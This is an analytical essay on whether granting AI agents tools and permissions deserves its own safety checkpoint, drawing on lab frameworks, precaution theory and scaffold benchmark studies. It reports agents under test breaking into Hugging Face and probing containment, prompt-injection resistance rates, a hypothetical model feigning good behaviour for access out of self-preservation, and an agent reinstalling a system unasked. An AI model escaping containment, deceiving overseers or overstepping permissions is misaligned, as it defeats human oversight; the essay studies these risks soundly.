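# Tools, Permissions and Autonomy as a Separate Checkpoint for AI Precaution

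## What an AI agent is and where precaution is applied now

An AI agent is an AI model that works inside a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Agents write and run code, search the web and fill in forms, and they can move money or change live computer systems when someone gives them access. A language model alone only takes in text and puts out text, so someone has to connect it to tools before it can do any of this.

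The companies that develop the most advanced models already make safety decisions about how to train them and when to release them. A newer proposal treats connecting a model to tools as a separate decision and would add a permission checkpoint there. Anyone who wanted to give an agent more access, or let it work with less supervision, would have to justify the step to someone with the power to refuse.

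### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to pay its monthly web-hosting bill, provided the amount matches the contract.

1. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, puts together the model's input. This contains the firm's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool, with its name and the details it needs.
2. The model generates text. Here the text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool for reading files and gives the location of the invoice. Nobody has opened the invoice yet.
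3. The scaffold checks the request. Does the tool exist? Do the firm's rules let this agent read that folder? Does a person have to approve first?
4. Ordinary software executes the call, using passwords or keys that the model need never see. If the call goes to an outside party such as a bank, the bank's computers run checks of their own.
5. The scaffold adds the result, either the invoice or an error message, to the model's input and runs the model again.

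On the next pass the model might request the contract, and on the pass after that it might generate `{"tool": "send_payment", "payee": "Northway Hosting", "amount": 240}`. This is a line of text, and it moves money only because the firm has attached software that turns such lines into bank transfers. In a chat window without tools, the same line does nothing. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

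*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a compact working example of an agent. The agent and the environment it acts on run in separate containers, which are sealed-off software compartments. The agent sends each action as a small block of labelled data, and the environment returns files and a notice of whether the session is over. An outer script starts the agent and resumes it when it stops. A single start can set off many model calls, programs and actions before control returns to the script. The agent's container can reach the internet only through a relay that allows a short list of domains. Because this limit is enforced outside the model, it holds whatever text the model generates, unless the relay has a flaw.

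A check on the call itself, as in step 3, covers only what the call contains. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys proposed mechanisms. Some test the tool's name and arguments against a set of rules before the call runs. Others confine the process that runs the tool, or intercept the browser's web requests, because a call that looks harmless can have downstream effects that the first check doesn't cover. The tools may be part of the scaffold or be reached through a shared interface such as the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

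### Model, scaffold, permission, autonomy

The model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers that usually stays the same from one use to the next. The scaffold, which Rodionov and many other researchers also call a harness, is everything that turns the model into an agent. Rodionov includes the prompts, tools, memory and control logic.

A permission is an agent's standing ability to cause a specific effect outside its own text, such as reading a folder or charging a card. Zhou and Zhang distinguish having a tool from having permission to use it. A payment tool can be on the scaffold's list while the firm's rules refuse every payment above 100 dollars. A single task can also require several permissions. In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. It needs permission to read the records and, if it passes them to an outside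 service for processing, permission to disclose them. It needs further permissions to share the draft with a second agent for review and to send the finished report outside the organisation. The user typically states only the goal, and the permissions needed depend on how the agent chooses to reach it.

A permission grant is the act of giving an agent a permission, and it can happen by accident, as when an engineer leaves an old password in a folder the agent can read.

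Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy regardless of the model's ability or the agent's environment. They illustrate this by keeping the model, tools and environment fixed and varying only the user's role, from directing every move to only watching.

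The same model, with identical weights, can do very different things depending on the tools and permissions it has. As a chat assistant, it has a scaffold that only passes messages back and forth. It can explain how to delete a database, but a person would have to do the deleting, and each reply waits for the next message. As a read-only research agent, it has a search engine, a page reader and a folder of reports. It might work unsupervised for an hour and produce a memo, but it can't alter any files. If it also has a shell, a text interface for commanding a computer directly, and a company payment card, it can install and run programs, delete whatever its account on the machine can delete, and rent more computers.

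In those cases permissions and autonomy rise together, but they can also vary separately. The firm could require a person to approve every command and purchase, which would leave the agent with wide permissions and little autonomy. It could also let the read-only agent run unattended for a month. Feng and colleagues compare two such agents. One can call only a calculator but processes calculations all day in the background without supervision, while the other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what to do. The firm could also put a weaker model into the scaffold with the shell, which would lower model capability (what a model can do when well prompted and equipped) without changing the permissions.

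The separation is conceptual, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's capabilities may influence its autonomy. For example, letting a model run unattended overnight achieves little if it loses track of its task after ten minutes. Still, someone can change any one of the four settings without changing the others, and different people can make each change.

By late 2026, agents are everyday working tools. OpenAI's customers run its coding agent, Codex, on their own computers. OpenAI employees can give models used internally access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously attack its containment, trying to reach the internet or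 contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says it expects models to drive most security work soon.

### From training to release

A frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what current AI can do, goes through four stages: training, testing, internal use and release. Training starts with huge amounts of text and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Many of those tasks involve tools, so a model can act as an agent long before its developer has finished it. During testing, which overlaps with training, evaluators measure dangerous abilities and try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer's own staff then use the model internally. Finally, the developer releases it through a product, through an interface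 that other companies build on, or as a file that anyone can download.

In its November 2026 account, OpenAI treats training and testing as a single research stage, followed by internal and then external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model advances. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During research, OpenAI cannot yet count on a model's alignment (the match between its behaviour and its developers' intentions), so it relies mainly on confinement and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As access widens in deployment, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI rebuilt much of this containment after July 2026, when agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

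The underlying thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. They are levels of model capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it, and OpenAI says it would halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. For High biological capability, safeguards against misuse are required before external deployment. For High cyber capability, OpenAI also wants safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board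 committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI considers access at several points in this framework. It tests models with the best scaffolds available and treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better scaffolds may be developed later. It accepts restricted permissions as one possible argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, if they could plausibly bring the system to a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples of such changes are fine-tuning (further training on new data), the release of a model's weights and "significant new features". A powerful new tool might count as a feature, and the advisory group decides ambiguous cases.

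Since the summer, OpenAI has added rules that apply more directly to tool use. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of its Sol model. For Astra, a stronger model that it judged might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. It also said it would develop the Preparedness Framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement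 learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. A parallel document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties in California and the European Union, including some that apply to internal use.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that text with version 3, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards fall short. The policy now relies more on published plans for safety work and on Risk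 Reports. Version 3.2, released in April 2026, authorises Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of those reports and approve the reviewers.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels. Version 3 extended those reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. As with OpenAI's thresholds, the trigger for review is chiefly what the model can do.

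### What precaution means

The precautionary principle began in environmental policy. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is narrower than the principle's reputation, because it does not require anyone to ban whatever lacks a proof of safety.

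Stronger versions do come close to that, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they contradict themselves, because precautions carry risks too. A rule against every uncertain danger would forbid both releasing a new drug and withholding it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers an answer to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He divides a precautionary rule into a harm condition (how bad the threatened outcome must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for the threat must be) and a remedy. Different choices for these parts give different rules. For example, a rule might restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism leads from it to catastrophe. The choice of rule is governed by proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must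 not also condemn it, and efficiency means that the less costly of the remaining precautions is preferable. In the case of climate change, there is a plausible mechanism from unchecked emissions to catastrophe, but Steel sees none from a sensible programme of emission cuts, so the rule supports the cuts without also forbidding them. His answer to Sunstein depends on this difference between the activity and the remedy, which has to be shown separately for each remedy.

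Steel's parts also fit the rules that AI developers have written for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the harm condition very high, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The knowledge condition requires an identifiable causal path to the harm, together with test results and the advisory group's judgement that a model has reached the threshold, but the harm need not have occurred. The remedy is safeguards before deployment or, at the Critical level, a halt. Proportionality appears in the advisory group's aim of making its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can, and in a clause on competitors. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly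 acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

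## The case for a separate checkpoint, premise by premise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly tie their precautions to a model's capabilities. The argument for a permission checkpoint has five steps and starts from what the model can access.

1. The harm an AI system can cause depends on what it can affect as well as on its model capability.
2. People set and change permissions after training, often apart from any release, and often they are not the people who trained the model.
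3. Decisions about training and release therefore miss some of the riskiest changes.
4. At the moment of the grant, precaution is cheap and reversible compared with stopping a training run or recalling a model.
5. So the grant deserves its own checkpoint.

Premises 1 and 2 hold up well. Premises 3 and 4 are true of some permissions and false of others, and much of the disagreement over the conclusion comes from people having different permissions in mind.

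### Premise 1: reach matters as well as ability

Safety researchers often call the things a system can act on its affordances. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines them as the resources in a system's environment and its opportunities for influence. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Apollo's Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, works backwards from an AI system's effects to their causes and argues that auditing should be proportional to both capabilities and available affordances. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as the three pillars of agency, and argues that dangerous agency needs all three.

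Even a weak model can wipe a disk by accident if it has access to a shell. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* gives the example of an agent that goes looking for an old email. Its search fails, so it rewrites the search script. The new script produces an error, so it installs a missing component, which causes a new conflict, and a few steps later it may reinstall the whole system without asking. Each step looks reasonable on its own. A chatbot without tools that reasoned just as badly would only have given bad advice.

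The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can affect. A calculator and a shell each take up one line in its tool list, but the calculator only returns a number to the model, while the shell lets the agent install more tools for itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line. It ranks systems on five levels, from a model whose output a program prints to one that writes and runs new code. At the first four levels, according to the paper, the developer controls which code the system can reach and can, for example, block contact with outside parties. At the fifth, the system can open security gaps that the developer did not foresee. So premise 1 has to be about the effects of tools, and reviewers at a checkpoint can approve the calculator quickly and spend their time on the shell.

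A model with no tools is harder to classify, because it can persuade its user to act for it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. They write that such a person has no affordances. But many people with the syndrome can still blink, and at least one of them dictated a book with the help of another person. A text-only model can likewise act through its reader, as far as the reader is able and willing. Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI model inside a sealed test environment still has some affordances, because people operate it and read what it writes.

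Suppose the small firm with the hosting bill uses a chatbot without tools, and the chatbot convinces the bookkeeper that the hosting company has changed its bank account. The bookkeeper still sends the money to the wrong place. Premise 1 still holds, since the harm happened through a permission, but the permission was the bookkeeper's, so a checkpoint on grants to agents would not have covered it. A payment limit or the bank's check on new payees might have stopped the transfer, because those controls apply no matter who orders the payment.

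In practice, the bookkeeper might hesitate and phone the hosting company, and each attempt at persuasion takes up a person's time, whereas an agent with a shell can run thousands of commands overnight. But release testing doesn't reliably cover persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasive abilities under the Preparedness Framework, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area. Persuasion is therefore a weakness in the case for the checkpoint, and it has to be addressed by other means.

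### Premise 2: who sets permissions, and when

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes four parties who can misuse or weaken an AI system: the developer, the deployer who serves the model or builds it into a product, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold for it. The developer has the most control during training. Once the model is deployed, any of the four may be able to change what it can access, often without the others knowing.

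Some grants happen without anyone deciding on them at the time. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes agents that discover other agents while they run and start interacting with them. It also favours letting an employee's AI assistant inherit the employee's document rights, so that the organisation need not write its rules twice. If a promotion gives the employee access to more documents, the assistant gains it too, though nobody has changed its settings.

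Users give agents authority in passing. Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation that either permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant. Someone who clicks "always allow" to get rid of a pop-up has expanded the grant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between approving many actions by hand and letting a language model decide on permissions.

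A change of settings is the clearest example. The firm blocks any payment by the agent above 100 dollars, and then an administrator raises the limit to 10,000 dollars. The model, the scaffold and the tool list stay the same, and no company has released anything, but the most the firm can lose on one mistaken payment is now a hundred times higher.

Premise 2 describes a common pattern, but it has exceptions. A company that builds both the model and the product can set the main permissions at launch, and developers already give models tools during reinforcement learning. In those cases, the same people may control training, release and permissions.

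### Premise 3: what a release decision catches

Legal thresholds based on training computation are easy to avoid. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari notes that neither covered inference, the running of a model after training. An operator could connect a trained model to a power grid without coming any closer to either threshold.

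Company reviews look at more than training, and ChatGPT agent is the best test of what they catch. OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025 with a research tool, a remote browser that it operated by sight, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. Fortune (2025) reported that it was also the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI thus appeared to have treated giving a model tools as the dangerous step.

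OpenAI gave a different reason. It wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the definition of High. Fortune went further than the card when it reported that the label means the model can give such help. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to High, the new one was slightly better, and the company reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security non-profit, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

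The tools did improve performance somewhat. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, found that it performed at roughly the level of OpenAI's earlier o3 model, but better on tasks that benefit from finding and combining several sources. On ten hard biology questions that depend mostly on searching the literature, and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio also got an accidental comparison when the agent's behaviour apparently changed during two other tests. It began answering after one short burst of reasoning, without its usual chain of searches and code, and scored below o3 on the selected questions. The samples are very small, and other experts invited by OpenAI found the agent stronger on plain knowledge questions than on tasks that required it to act.

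OpenAI's later decisions also suggest that the High label applies to the model itself. The company gave the same biological classification to gpt-5-thinking, which was part of a general model release. In August 2026 it treated the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which power ordinary ChatGPT conversations, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Biological misuse, like the case of the persuaded bookkeeper, depends on a person to act. The person has to do the laboratory work and the system mainly supplies knowledge, so the natural place for a safeguard is on what the system tells people. OpenAI put one there, using two automated monitors that scan user messages, tool calls and answers. A separate permission checkpoint would have added little against this threat.

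It would add more against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Here OpenAI did treat access as the problem. It wrote that an attack could do more damage than in previous launches because the agent had more tools at once. Part of its answer was to restrict permissions and autonomy:

- When the agent was logged in to an email or bank account through the visual browser, it paused if the user stopped watching.
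- The terminal could use the network only to download images and certain datasets.
- The agent had no access to ChatGPT's memory of the user.

The model needed those limits. When OpenAI tested it without the surrounding protections, it resisted 67 per cent of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data through the visual browser. An earlier browsing agent based on o3 had resisted 75 per cent.

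OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of the three limits. If it lifted all of them at once, the model would be the same, and so would its score on every biology test. The theft of one customer's mailbox is also far below the scale of harm that the Preparedness Framework covers. The framework would therefore give OpenAI no clear reason to review the change, though OpenAI might well review it under some other internal process.

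Premise 3 is therefore strong for theft, fraud and accidents, but weak for harms that come mainly from what people learn from a model. Whether the missed changes include some of the *riskiest* depends mostly on cybersecurity, where an agent with a shell and a network connection can use knowledge to do damage without a laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release decision could have applied to the agents.

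### Premise 4: cheap and reversible?

Part of premise 4 is hard to dispute. Refusing to grant a tool or permission does not affect the model, the product or any other customer. Stopping a training run leaves expensive computers and staff idle, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

A company can withdraw an agent's permission, though, and still may not be able to undo what the agent has already done. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for governing agents at ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy the company allows it. The company can raise or lower that autonomy without reassessing the agent's abilities. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions. They do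 not say the same of an agent that generates and executes control commands for a chemical process. Revoking that agent's access after a bad command would prevent further commands but would not undo the first. Payments and leaked customer files are also harder to undo than changes to a repository.

One reason to ask before granting a permission is that withdrawing it gets harder over time. After an agent has handled all the invoices for a year, the bookkeeper may have left, and withdrawing the permission would mean hiring someone. The system also has to support revocation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that most commercial agents give users continuous control, but few systems in the research literature let them edit or revoke permissions they have already granted.

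The burden also depends on how many grants someone has to check. Refusing one grant disrupts little, but a large firm may make thousands a month, and reviewing each one would slow down harmless work. When OpenAI restricted tool use after the break-in, it also had to pause research runs. Premise 4 holds for a single risky permission that somebody examines before an agent first uses it, but for permissions in bulk it holds only if most of them never reach a reviewer.

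### Could the release decision do the job?

Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the fifth step. They could argue that developers already have a point at which to stop, the release decision, and should assess the whole system then.

ChatGPT agent is an example of a combined review working. OpenAI's reviewers looked at the model, its tools and its safeguards together, and the product launched with limits on its terminal and memory. A combined review can catch interactions that two separate bodies might miss, such as a model becoming more useful to a malicious person once it can search many sources. It also keeps responsibility in one place, with the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership.

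A review can only assess a system that exists. When a developer sells access to a model, thousands of other companies later build scaffolds around it, and the developer's reviewers can't examine payment limits that a customer hasn't set yet. They could require a new review whenever someone widens an agent's permissions, but if that review can end in refusal, it is a permission checkpoint, whichever department runs it.

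If a product's maker also controls the model and the main permissions, a whole-system release review is enough, as long as the maker reopens it when permissions change. A separate checkpoint is justified when another party grants the permissions, or when an agent gets access before there is a release to review.

### Is the checkpoint too late?

Two groups of researchers would intervene earlier. Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They collected claims about agents' benefits and harms from product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, efficiency and safety. For some values, greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An agent that needs less guidance, for instance,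 is more helpful but also more likely to replace someone's job. For safety, security and privacy, they find that risk rises as people cede control. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

Their argument rests on reasoning and examples rather than measured rates of harm, but the reasoning about safety is sound as far as it goes. If an agent can write any program, nobody can list in advance what it might do. The definition is harder to apply because ordinary coding agents also write and run code. They are permitted only because of the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", and the constraints on a coding agent are largely permissions, such as which folders it can change and whether it can use the network. Removing a network block could therefore turn an acceptable agent into a forbidden one, even if the model and scaffold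 stayed the same. Mitchell and colleagues write about development, but a permission checkpoint is where someone could enforce their rule.

Bengio and colleagues disagree more deeply with the checkpoint. They think the danger arises in training, where a model learns by imitating people or pursuing rewards and may acquire goals that its developers did not choose. Self-preservation worries them most, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. A capable model with such a goal could have reason to behave well until it had the access it needed. The gatekeeper, meaning whoever can refuse a grant, would then be judging the model on a record of good behaviour that was no evidence of what it would do next.

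They propose a different kind of system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the available observations, with a probability for each. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate how probable the answer is. The aim of training is a single correct probability for every question, which would leave the system no freedom to choose an answer for its influence on the reader. It would have no lasting goals and would carry nothing over from one question to the next. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments. Operators could also put it in front of an ordinary agent, to estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

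If this worked, it would remove a danger that no permission checkpoint can address. But in 2025 it was a research plan, and its short-term version was a guardrail made by further training an existing model. Bengio and colleagues also concede that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent after training. A user would ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answer, feed the result back in and ask again. The same loop makes an agent out of any language model. They conclude that technical measures are not enough and that societies also need laws and treaties. Even if a model learned no goals in training, someone would need to control what people connect it to, so their proposal and the checkpoint complement each other better than the talk of "too late" suggests.

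### The vague line between tool and agent

Mitchell and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They observe that people use the word "agent" for everything from a single prompt and response to a customer-support system that works through many steps. A critic can fairly ask how a rule could depend on whether a system is an agent if nobody can say where the boundary is.

The rule doesn't require a gatekeeper to settle whether software counts as an agent before deciding whether it may make payments of up to 10,000 dollars. A permission covers a specific operation, so an organisation can list it and check it. Each grant usually has a date, a person who made it and an entry in a settings file.

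Some vagueness remains. When an assistant inherits access, as with the promoted employee's assistant, there may be no moment when anyone grants it. Somebody also has to decide which permissions are big enough to examine. Reading the web made ChatGPT agent better at some of the biology questions, even though it looks harmless compared with using a shell. Any cut-off will look arbitrary near the edge, as a 100-dollar payment limit does to someone with a bill for 101. We should therefore expect mistakes close to the line, but the difference between a calculator and a shell is still clear.

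### Can precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option when all of them carry risk, and this objection applies directly to permission grants. Suppose an agent finds a security flaw in its own company's servers and asks for permission to install the fix. The agent might break the service, or an attacker might have tricked it into asking. If the company refuses, the flaw stays open until a person has time to fix it.

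Sunstein also explained that people tend to overlook this because they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind and give losses more weight than gains they never received. When an agent deletes a researcher's email, as reportedly happened early in 2026, it makes the news, but nobody reports on a fix that a cautious administrator put off. Gatekeepers will therefore probably lean towards refusing too much, and they won't see most of what is lost as a result.

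Steel's reply, proportionality, works well for routine grants. Giving an agent unlimited payment access could plausibly lead to a serious loss, while making it wait carries no comparable risk because a person can pay the invoice in the meantime. With the security fix, either granting or refusing access could lead to serious harm, so Steel's consistency requirement rules out both a flat refusal and an unlimited grant. The company then has to look for a narrower remedy, such as permission to change one server for one hour, with a tested way to undo the change.

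Proportionality also limits how much the argument from catastrophe can justify. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle because superintelligent agents could cause extreme harm and nobody knows how likely that is. They say the principle requires careful evaluation before anyone takes such risks. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators weigh the downsides of those precautions. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an invoice tool, and a gatekeeper who used it to hold up every small grant of permission would fail Steel's efficiency test.

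*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets out a more proportionate arrangement. Agents hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easily reversed, provided they meet conditions an organisation can verify, such as a current safety certification. They get access to sensitive systems only when they need it and only for the length of the task, with approval from a person or an outside party if necessary. Permissions lapse automatically when their conditions no longer hold. Zheng and colleagues add a useful procedure for the cases in between. If the risk at one level of autonomy is unacceptable, the reviewer tries a lower one, down to a level at which the agent acts only when a person calls on it. They expect this to leave an acceptable option for most applications. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company redesigns the application before deploying it.

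## How tools and scaffolding change what a model can do

To judge an agent's risk before granting it a permission, a reviewer needs to know what the underlying model can do, and usually relies on the developer's test scores. Those scores depend on the scaffold the testers used. A model can fall below a danger threshold in its developer's tests and, with the same weights, exceed it a month later in a better scaffold.

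### Why a test of the bare model can read low

Suppose a model writes a working program on its first try 30 per cent of the time, so it scores 30 on a test that allows one try. With access to a shell, it can run the program, read the error message and try again, for up to five tries in total. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Real tries aren't independent, because a model that misreads a problem tends to misread it again, and this makes the gain smaller. The error messages make the gain larger, since each one gives the model information it lacked before.

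Tools also give a model abilities that it could not gain by retrying. A search engine can find a fact the model never learned, a Python program can do long arithmetic exactly, and notes saved to a file remain available when a task exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the part of that ability a test misses. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure this gap. It surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, including tools and scaffolds, and converted each gain into the extra training computation needed to match it. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation. In a 2025 paper on forecasting agents' abilities, Pimpale, Højmark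 and colleagues compared weak and strong elicitation of Claude Sonnet 3.5. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), the model scored 33 per cent with weak elicitation and 62.2 per cent with strong elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

Testers therefore tend to treat their results as lower bounds, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, describes its estimates the same way. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. Reporting a lower bound is honest, but a gatekeeper can't tell from it how much higher the true figure is.

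### One model, three scaffolds

Starace tried to measure that distance under controlled conditions. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 tasks for general assistants, which require web browsing, file reading and reasoning over several steps. The study used 139 of them, 53 from the easiest of three levels and 86 from the second, and ran five models on each: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Starace registered the hypotheses publicly before collecting data, so nobody could fit them to the results afterwards. Each model worked inside three scaffolds:

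- ReAct is the standard agent loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles. One writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and the last judges the answer and can send it back for more work.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools. A fresh prompt then follows the plan.

The study planned 6,255 runs, with three attempts at every question, and 5,907 finished. The largest gap between scaffolds for a single model was 28 percentage points, for Opus 4.7, which got 56 per cent of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84 per cent with Planner-Actor-Rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points on the harder questions and 4 on the easier ones. More structure could also lower scores. Haiku, the weakest model, scored 46 per cent on the easier questions with either of the first two scaffolds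 and 23 per cent with planner-then-executor.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest. The study rejects the prediction, but GPT-5.5's small gap is a reason not to conclude that stronger models depend more on their scaffolds. A model's developer was a better predictor of its sensitivity to scaffolding than its strength was.

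One weakness of the 28-point figure is that the scaffolds had different tools. All three had a shell and Python, but ReAct kept the benchmark's default set, which included a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, and Opus's scores on the two were within about two points of each other, so tools could account for nearly all of Opus's gap. The same comparison still shows a gap of 26 points for Haiku on the harder questions, and 11 for Gemini.

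A difference in tools matters as much to a reviewer as a difference in loops, because the reviewer is approving the whole system. The ReAct agent did badly even though it had a shell and a full browser, and so could reach at least as much of the outside world as the other two systems. Permissions limit what an agent can touch, but they are a poor guide to how well it will use that access.

The second weakness is that 314 runs failed after Anthropic's service began returning an error code partway through that the company's own software kit couldn't read. All the failed runs used Claude models in the two more structured scaffolds. Opus's gap on the harder questions is 14 points if the lost runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are left out. At least some of the crashes came after the software had trimmed earlier web results from the model's input, which happens in long runs, so the lost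 runs may have been harder than average. The true gap is probably between the two figures. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, contrary to the registered plan, so none of these scores reflects the models' full ability.

### Large gaps and small ones in coding

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the case for large effects.

The 2026 paper collects cases in which only the software around the model changed. Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with its developer's scaffold than with a public one. On a smaller version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in a scaffold designed for software repair and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

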